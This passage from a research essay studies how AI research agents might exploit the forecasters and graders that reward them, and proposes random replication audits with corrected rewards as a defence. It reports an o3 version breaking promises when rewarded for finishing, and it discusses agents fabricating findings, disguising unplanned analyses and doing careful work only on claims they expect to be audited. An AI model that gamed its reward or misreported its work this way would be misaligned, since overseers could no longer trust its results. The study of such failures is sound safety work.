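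| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

A research agent like the late version might change its methods whenever it learned what forecasters look for. If it read that forecasters distrust unplanned analyses, it might start to plan its analyses in advance, or describe unplanned ones as planned. The forecaster can't tell from the report alone which it did. The experiment is only indirect evidence for this, because it relied on implanted beliefs and mostly used coding tasks. The trend was also stronger in some tests than in others.

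### Errors that reviewers miss

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) examine the use of AI agents for AI safety research. They argue that training tends to leave the mistakes that are hardest to find. If reviewers' approval determines the reward, training discourages only the errors that reviewers notice.

Suppose 1,000 reports contain 50 coding mistakes and 50 bad assumptions. Reviewers catch 90% of the coding mistakes and 10% of the bad assumptions, so they catch half of all errors. If training cuts the coding mistakes to 5 but doesn't reduce the bad assumptions, reviewers catch about 9 or 10 of the remaining 55 errors, or 17%.

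The reports in this example have improved. Reviewers miss about 45 errors, down from 50, so concentration alone doesn't mean more errors get through. But people who remember the old detection rate may trust an approved report too much. The number of missed errors would rise only if training also made bad assumptions more common, which could happen if such assumptions lead to more impressive results.

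Bowkis and colleagues add that AI systems may make different mistakes from people, so reviewers' experience helps less. Agents that share training data and weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) may also repeat the same error across many papers. If ten findings rest on the same false assumption, ten forecasts of 0.8 are little better than one, because all ten findings could fail together.

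Bowkis and colleagues' argument is strongest when nobody can safely test the conclusion. They worry that flawed research could lead people to deploy a dangerous AI system, and that they might discover the mistake too late. A false finding about text-message reminders does much less harm, and somebody can replicate the study. The argument is therefore weaker for social science, provided that somebody does run replications.

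### Whether forecasters can keep up

These problems are worst when the forecaster stays the same while the agent adapts. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) offer a theoretical response in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*. They study a statistician who expects people to manipulate a model's inputs. Starting from unmanipulated data, the statistician can build a model that predicts equally well from manipulated inputs, in part by lowering its baseline to allow for gaming.

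If polished wording added 0.15 to the forecast for every agent's report, the forecaster could subtract 0.15. But the forecaster has to know how agents will respond, because if some polish their reports more than others, subtracting the average leaves the ranking wrong.

Better graders have also been harder to exploit in experiments. Mahmoud and colleagues used a stronger grader that agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria before training. The panel rejected between 15% and 28% of new credits, and this share didn't rise. This grader was an existing general-purpose model, so a developer may gain a lot just by using a more capable forecaster.

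More training data also helps. Wang, Du and colleagues had graders pick the best of 64 answers. When the graders were trained on 5,000 comparisons, 42% of the apparent gain wasn't real. That share fell to 25% with 20,000 comparisons and 17% with 80,000. They also cite earlier work in which repeated retraining reduced the problem, though by less each time. Adding training data on this scale isn't directly possible for replication forecasters, because only several hundred replication outcomes exist.

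Two simpler defences led to worse results in the same experiment. With no defence, judges preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's 67% of the time, so training had helped despite the exploitation. This fell to 60% with a penalty for long answers and to 61% when the reward was the lower of two graders' scores. Combining two forecasters may therefore help little if an agent can find something that both overrate.

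A developer could also ignore the cues that are easiest to fake. Herzenstein and colleagues' model lost only a little accuracy on average when the text was left out. A forecaster used to reward an agent may be better without the text, even though it would be less accurate on ordinary papers. Requiring the agent to commit to an analysis before it sees the data would once again make a small p-value hard to obtain.

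After each such repair, the agent can learn to exploit the revised forecaster. Wahi distinguishes training against a grader that never changes from a cycle in which the grader's owner repairs a weakness and further training adapts to the repair. For replication, this cycle favors the agent because it can change its behavior within days, while the outcomes that would expose that behavior may take months or years to arrive.

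## Replicating a random sample of claims

Nobody can predict every way an agent might exploit its forecasters, but a developer can still remove the incentive to do so by replicating a random sample of the agent's claims and enlarging the resulting corrections to its reward. Each replication is an audit of the forecast that set the reward.

The agent first submits its finished report, and the forecaster gives the claim a probability F of replicating. The developer then draws lots and audits the claim with a known probability q, such as 0.05. Let A be 1 if the developer audits the claim and 0 otherwise, and let Y be 1 if the claim passes replication and 0 if it fails. The agent's reward is

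F + (A/q)(Y − F).

Without an audit, A is 0 and the agent receives F. The draw ignores both the claim and the forecast, so A/q averages q/q = 1, and the average reward for a claim with outcome Y is

F + 1 × (Y − F) = Y.

Over many claims, the average reward therefore equals the agent's true replication rate, however bad F is. Suppose the agent inflates the forecast to 0.95 for a claim that is certain to fail. With q = 0.05, it receives 0.95 in 95 cases out of 100 and 0.95 − 0.95/0.05 = −18.05 in the other five, which averages exactly 0. Correcting each payment when its claim resolves has the same property, but only if every claim resolves. With random sampling, replicating one claim in twenty is enough, because each correction is twenty times as large.

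Statisticians have long used this kind of formula. In simulations, F would be a control variate, a quantity that is easy to compute and is used to cancel part of the noise in a correlated quantity that is hard to compute. Prediction-powered inference is a newer, related method. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as combining a small labelled sample with predictions for a large unlabelled one. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, use the average of the expression above to estimate a population mean, and show that it reduces to prediction-powered inference when every case has the same chance of selection. Their predictor can be any machine-learning model, since a poor one makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

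### How much the forecasts save

If the average reward doesn't depend on F, it may seem odd to pay for forecasts at all. They are useful because they make the reward less noisy. For a given claim, the only random part is A, which has variance q(1 − q). The reward multiplies A by (Y − F)/q, so the variance from the draw is (Y − F)²(1 − q)/q. Averaging this over claims and adding the variation in the outcomes themselves gives

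Var(Y) + ((1 − q)/q) × E[(Y − F)²].

The last factor is the Brier score. If half of the claims replicate, Var(Y) is 0.25, and with q = 0.05 the multiplier is 19. The table's last column shows how many audits per 1,000 claims would bring the variance to 5.0 for each forecast.

| Forecast | Brier score | Variance of the reward when q = 0.05 | Audits per 1,000 claims for a variance of 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
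| 0 for every claim | 0.50 | 9.75 | 95 |
| 0.5 for every claim | 0.25 | 5.00 | 50 |
| Markets in the four pooled projects | 0.192 | 3.90 | 39 |
| A hypothetical better forecaster | 0.10 | 2.15 | 21 |

Replacing 0 with a constant 0.5 reduces the number of audits from 95 to 50 and requires no forecasting skill. Forecasts as good as the markets' would save another 11 of those 50, or about a fifth. Forecasts with a Brier score of 0.10 would save more than half of the 50, but no forecaster in the large replication projects has come close to that score.

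A forecaster that the agent has learned to exploit is worse than no forecaster, because it makes the reward noisier. Suppose the agent learns to get a forecast of 0.95 for every claim, while only 10% of its claims replicate. The Brier score is then about 0.81, and the variance of the reward is about 15.5, compared with 1.8 for a constant forecast of 0.1. The average reward is still 0.10, so the agent has gained nothing, but the developer needs far more audits to see that. To reduce the variance, the developer can multiply F by a factor between 0 and 1 wherever it appears in the formula, and lower the factor as the forecasts get worse. Prediction-powered inference has a similar tuning step. The average remains correct as long as the developer sets the factor before drawing the sample.

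The formula can't produce more information than the audits contain. Suppose one version of an agent produces findings that replicate 50% of the time, and another version's replicate 60% of the time. If each produces 1,000 findings and the developer audits 50 from each, using forecasts as good as the markets', the standard error of the difference in average reward is about 0.09, almost as large as the real difference of 0.10. With 5,000 findings and 250 audits from each version, the standard error falls to about 0.04, which is small enough to tell the versions apart most of the time. For comparison, SCORE completed replications of 164 papers in total.

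### Large penalties

For a claim with a forecast of 0.8, the possible rewards when q = 0.05 are:

- 0.8 if the developer doesn't audit the claim;
- 0.8 + 0.2/0.05 = 4.8 if an audit succeeds;
- 0.8 − 0.8/0.05 = −15.2 if an audit fails.

One failed audit cancels the rewards from 19 unaudited claims. If the forecast is right, an honest claim of this kind will be audited and fail one time in 100 (0.05 × 0.2). Training would then push the agent away from everything it did in that attempt, including what it did well. The effect averages out over a long enough run, but judging by the variance figures, the run would probably have to be very long.

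Capping the penalties, say at −1, would restore most of the reward for fooling the forecaster. The average reward for a claim that is certain to fail would be 0.95 × 0.8 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.71 instead of 0. Auditing more claims is the safer way to shrink the penalties. With q = 0.25, a failed audit of the same claim gives −2.4, but the developer has to pay for five times as many replications.

The developer could also spread the correction over similar claims. If audits show that the agent's subgroup findings replicate 30 percentage points less often than forecast, the developer can subtract 0.3 from the forecast for every subgroup finding. This keeps the rewards moderate but removes the guarantee, because the agent can still gain by choosing the subgroup findings that the forecaster overrates most.

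### Which claims to audit

Each claim can have its own audit probability q, and the average stays correct as long as the developer knows q and it is above zero. For a fixed budget, making q proportional to the square root of the expected squared error minimises the variance (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025, *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*). For a calibrated forecast F, the expected squared error is F(1 − F), which is largest at F = 0.5 and close to zero for confident forecasts.

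If a claim with a forecast of 0.5 has a 5% chance of an audit, the rule gives:

| Forecast | Chance of an audit | Reward after a failed audit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0% | −9.5 |
| 0.80 | 4.0% | −19.2 |
| 0.95 | 2.2% | −42.6 |
| 0.99 | 1.0% | −98.5 |

An agent that exploits its forecasters aims for the bottom row. If it submits 100 fabricated findings with forecasts of 0.99, there is a 37% chance under the variance-minimising rule that the developer audits none of them. With a 5% audit rate for every claim, that chance is 0.6%. The average reward is 0 under either rule, but under the variance-minimising rule it depends on very rare, very large penalties, which the agent may never receive during training.

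Li and colleagues show that sampling the cases where a model seems unsure can go wrong even when nobody is trying to exploit the rule. They estimated a presidential candidate's approval rate from survey data, using a model deliberately trained on too few people. The model misjudged its own uncertainty, and concentrating on the cases where it seemed unsure gave worse estimates than choosing people at random. They propose mixing the two rules, with more weight on random choice when the uncertainty estimates look unreliable. In large samples, the mixture is never less precise than random choice alone. However, this guarantee assumes a population that doesn't react to how it is sampled. Survey respondents fit that assumption because they don't change their answers when a statistician is less likely to ask for them.

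The square-root rule gives the opposite result once the developer stops assuming that confident forecasts are calibrated. Suppose half of the claims with a forecast of 0.95 are honest and have a 95% chance of replicating, while the other half are fabrications that always fail. The expected squared error is then 0.5 × 0.0475 + 0.5 × 0.9025 = 0.475, nearly twice the 0.25 for an honest claim with a forecast of 0.5. The rule would audit the confident claims more often, at 6.9% instead of 5%. So which claims to audit more often depends on how much exploitation the developer expects, and the developer can't learn how much there is without auditing some confident claims.

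### Envelope sampling

Audits can also help correct the forecaster before the agent trains on it, but a random sample of the agent's current findings may be a poor choice for this. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies which outputs experts should label to correct an AI judge. In its protocol, experts label a small number of outputs, and researchers use those labels to correct the judge and then train the model against the corrected judge.

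A judge can be accurate on nearly everything the untrained model writes and still overrate a few rare outputs. In their simplest example, a model has one good output and K bad ones, and the bad ones have a total probability of ε. The experts and the judge both score the good output 0, but the experts score each bad one −1, while the judge gives it a positive score γ.

If ε = 0.01 and γ = 1, the judge's mean squared error on the untrained model's outputs is only 0.01 × 2² = 0.04. Dandapanthula and colleagues assume that training multiplies the probability of each output by e^(β × score), up to a constant, where β is the optimisation pressure. With β = 6, the odds of a bad output rise from 0.01/0.99 to 0.01e⁶/0.99 ≈ 4.1, so about 80% of the trained model's outputs are bad.

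If each label corrects the judge only for the output that received it, the experts have to see all K bad outputs. Finding them by sampling normally from the untrained model takes on the order of (K/ε) log K labels. Envelope sampling takes on the order of K log K, and Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that no other way of sampling does substantially better. With ε = 0.01, envelope sampling needs roughly a hundredth as many labels.

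The method looks ahead to what training could produce. For each output, it considers every scoring rule that is reasonably close to the current judge and takes the highest probability that training on any of these rules would give the output. These maxima form the "envelope", and the experts label outputs in proportion to them. If s is the output's probability after training against the current judge, the maximum is

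s / (s + (1 − s)e^(−βσ)),

where σ is the largest error that the method allows for in the judge's score for that output.

When βσ = 3, an output with s = 0.5 has a maximum of 0.95 and one with s = 0.01 has a maximum of 0.17. The first goes from being 50 times as likely as the second to less than 6 times as likely. In practice, the developer trains a copy of the model against the current judge, draws outputs from the copy, and discards more of the common ones than of the rare ones.

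Labelling the trained copy's outputs is enough when the judge overrates all bad outputs equally. The reweighting helps when the judge overrates some bad outputs more than others, because the copy then mostly produces the most overrated ones and rarely produces the rest. It also helps when the judge underrates good, ordinary outputs, because training makes the copy produce them less often.

One of the two experiments used a small language model that writes clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded complete documentation, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs such as blood pressure. Another model rewrote the judge's instructions after seeing only eight labelled notes. The results after the longest training were:

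| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained after labelling ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained after labelling envelope notes | 1.0% | 0.658 |

In the other experiment, a model answered trivia questions after a user had endorsed a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model was wrong 3.1% of the time before training and 37.7% after training against this judge. With 256 ordinary labels the error rate was still above 33%, but with 256 envelope labels it was 2.1%. The error rates after training were calculated from the formula, without training the model.

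Several of the assumptions are hard to check. The true reward has to be reasonably close to the judge's score, and the developer usually can't verify that it is. Real training only approximates the formula. In the clinical experiment, a stronger language model supplied the labels in place of physicians. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that a wrong reward has a negligible effect on a common training method if the untrained model is unlikely enough to produce the output that receives it, because training hardly ever encounters that output. This is a reason to worry less about rare errors, at least for some kinds of training.

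The two results are compatible, since an output can be too rare to be likely in a small sample and still common enough for training. If 1.6% of ordinary notes contain three or more invented vital signs, a sample of eight has only a 12% chance of including such a note, but 10,000 training attempts would include about 160.

A developer could apply the method to research by training a copy of the agent against the forecaster and auditing what that copy reports. Eight audits would probably be much less informative than the eight clinical notes were, because a grader can find an invented blood pressure by comparing the note with the conversation, whereas a failed replication doesn't reveal what was wrong with the study. It may therefore be best to use some audits to look for the forecaster's weaknesses and a separate random sample of audits to correct the rewards.

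### A market that chose which studies to replicate

One project has already used forecasts to choose which studies to replicate, while picking some at random. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues started with 41 social science experiments from a leading journal. All had recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. For two weeks, 162 researchers traded on whether each result would replicate, knowing that the organisers would replicate the 12 studies with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest, and 2 drawn at random from the remaining 17.

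Of the 12 high-priced studies, 10 replicated (83%), compared with 4 of the 12 low-priced ones (33%). Neither of the two random picks replicated. The market had a Brier score of 0.188, and a survey taken beforehand had a score of 0.202. These scores probably overstate the forecasters' accuracy, since the organisers mostly selected studies on which the market was confident.

The organisers included random picks to give traders a reason to trade on every study. They could pay only on studies that somebody replicated. If the 17 middle studies had no chance of selection, a trader would gain nothing by correcting their prices, and would trade only on studies that looked likely to finish at the top or bottom. With two random picks, each middle study had a 2/17 chance of selection, and the organisers paid 17/2 = 8.5 tokens per correct share instead of 1. The expected payment was therefore 2/17 ×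 8.5 = 1 token for the middle studies too. The A/q in the agent's reward also divides a payment by the probability of selection. The agent's claims need the same treatment, because the agent would be certain to receive the forecast as its reward for any claim with no chance of an audit.

Replicating two randomly picked studies can give traders a reason to bet honestly, but two results are weak evidence about the other 15 studies. Both picks failed to replicate, so counting each 8.5 times to represent all 17 studies gives an estimated replication rate of 14/41, or 34%, for the full set of 41. If both had replicated, the estimate would have been 31/41, or 76%.

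Holzmeister and colleagues also mention that a laboratory should replicate the studies with the lowest prices if it wants to find false claims, and those priced near 50% if it wants to learn the most. Neither rule would reveal which of the agent's highly rated findings are false.

Even this set of fairly simple replications took from January 2022 to October 2023 to complete. The replications averaged 1,018 participants, each paid at least $1, so an average replication cost more than $1,000 before counting researchers' time. For a developer, the delay would be a bigger problem than the money.

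### Can AI make audits cheap?

AI systems can already do parts of this work. How much they can do depends largely on whether the audit needs new data or only a new analysis of existing data.

*ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Soós et al., 2026) tested AI agents on replications with new data. It used 39 claims from SCORE, 20 that had met the criterion for replication and 19 that had not. An agent had to extract the details of the study, search for suitable new data, plan the analysis, run it and give a verdict. Nguyen and colleagues supplied the data that the human team had used, so that a failed search would not spoil the later steps.

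The best agent, based on GPT-5, reached the same verdict as the human team for 30 of the 39 claims (76.9%). An agent based on o3 agreed with the team on 66.7% of claims, and one based on GPT-5-mini on 48.7%. The agents were good at running and repairing code but poor at finding data. In a search test on 19 studies, the GPT-5 agent found at least one of the required sources for 12 studies and all of them for 3.

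With 39 claims, the 95% interval for the best agent's accuracy runs from about 62% to 87%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do considerably better. Still, prediction markets were right about 73% of findings without seeing any new data. The GPT-5 agent had the new data and usually the human team's code, and was only slightly more accurate, though on different claims. If an audit gives the wrong verdict 23% of the time at random, a claim that always fails scores an average of 0.23 instead of 0, and one that always replicates scores 0.77 instead of 1. This would weaken the research agent's incentive to do better research but not remove it.

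About half of the benchmark's studies were experiments, for which the human teams had recruited new participants. The AI agents analysed the resulting data but didn't have to collect any, and collecting data is usually the slow part of a replication.

Reanalysing old data is much easier to automate. Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, gave Claude Opus 4.7 the claim, the paper and a dataset for each of 180 SCORE studies and had it write its own analysis. It analysed each study five times, for at most $5 per run. For 11 studies it produced no usable estimate. For the rest, it reached the original conclusion 80% of the time, but its estimated effect was within 0.05 standard deviations of the published one for only 24%. Most of the datasets came from the original studies. Where the original data were unavailable,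 Holtdirk and colleagues used data from replications, and the estimates matched the published ones less often.

For 82 of the studies, human analysts had also reanalysed the data. The model agreed with the original conclusion in 95% of these cases, and the humans did in 83%. Higher agreement isn't necessarily better in an audit. Holtdirk and colleagues point out that the model may have stayed closer to the paper's approach, while the human analysts were free to choose their own.

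The prototype in *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (Kubota, Yakura and colleagues, 2026) reruns a paper's analysis and revises its code until the results nearly match the published table or it runs out of attempts. This is a good way to discover steps that the paper left out, but it would be far too lenient as an audit, because each revision is meant to bring the results closer to the published ones.

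Reanalysis also can't show whether a finding will hold in new data. If an agent searched through hundreds of outcomes for one with a small p-value, correctly reanalysing that outcome will give the same p-value. Kubota and colleagues note that even flawless code can't make up for fabricated data. A developer could still afford to reanalyse every finding before the expensive audits begin, as long as the reanalysis result doesn't count as Y in the formula.

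A developer who controls the dataset can hide half of the participants from the agent and later run the agent's analysis on the hidden half. This takes seconds, so the developer can check every claim this way, and it would catch most flukes. The check works only if the agent never sees the hidden data and doesn't get repeated feedback from it. The hidden half also comes from the same place, time and questionnaire as the rest, so a claim that rests on a flaw in the design or the sample would still pass. Only an audit with independent data could find such a flaw.

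### Errors in the audits and influence over them

The guarantee that the average reward equals Y applies to the result of the replication, not to whether the claim is true. A claim with no real effect still passes the usual test 2.5% of the time, and a real effect sometimes fails. Holzmeister and colleagues chose sample sizes that gave a 90% chance of detecting an effect two-thirds as large as the original. If the true effect is half the size of the original, the chance falls to about 68%, so roughly a third of such audits would penalise the agent for a real, though exaggerated, finding. Larger audits reduce these errors but leave less money for other claims. Even a large audit will miss a design flaw that it copies from the original study, as happened with the hot hand.

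The proof also assumes that the agent can't affect the draw or the result. If the agent can predict which claims the developer will audit, it can do careful work on those and fabricate the rest. The developer should therefore draw lots only after the agent has submitted its final report. The auditors shouldn't know the forecast or have any contact with the agent.

Unfinished audits are a less obvious weakness, because an agent could learn to make claims that are hard to test. SCORE's teams completed 164 of the 198 replications they began. Suppose half of the audits that would have failed never produce a result, and the developer treats these claims as unaudited. A claim with a forecast of 0.8 that is certain to fail then receives an average reward of 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 instead of 0. Counting every unfinished audit as a failure would remove this incentive, but would also penalise honest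 claims whose replications fell through for unrelated reasons. It would be better for the auditors to check whether they could test each claim before the forecaster sees it, and for the developer to give no reward for claims they couldn't test. The agent would then have no reason to favour untestable claims, but it would also stop studying questions that the available laboratories can't handle.
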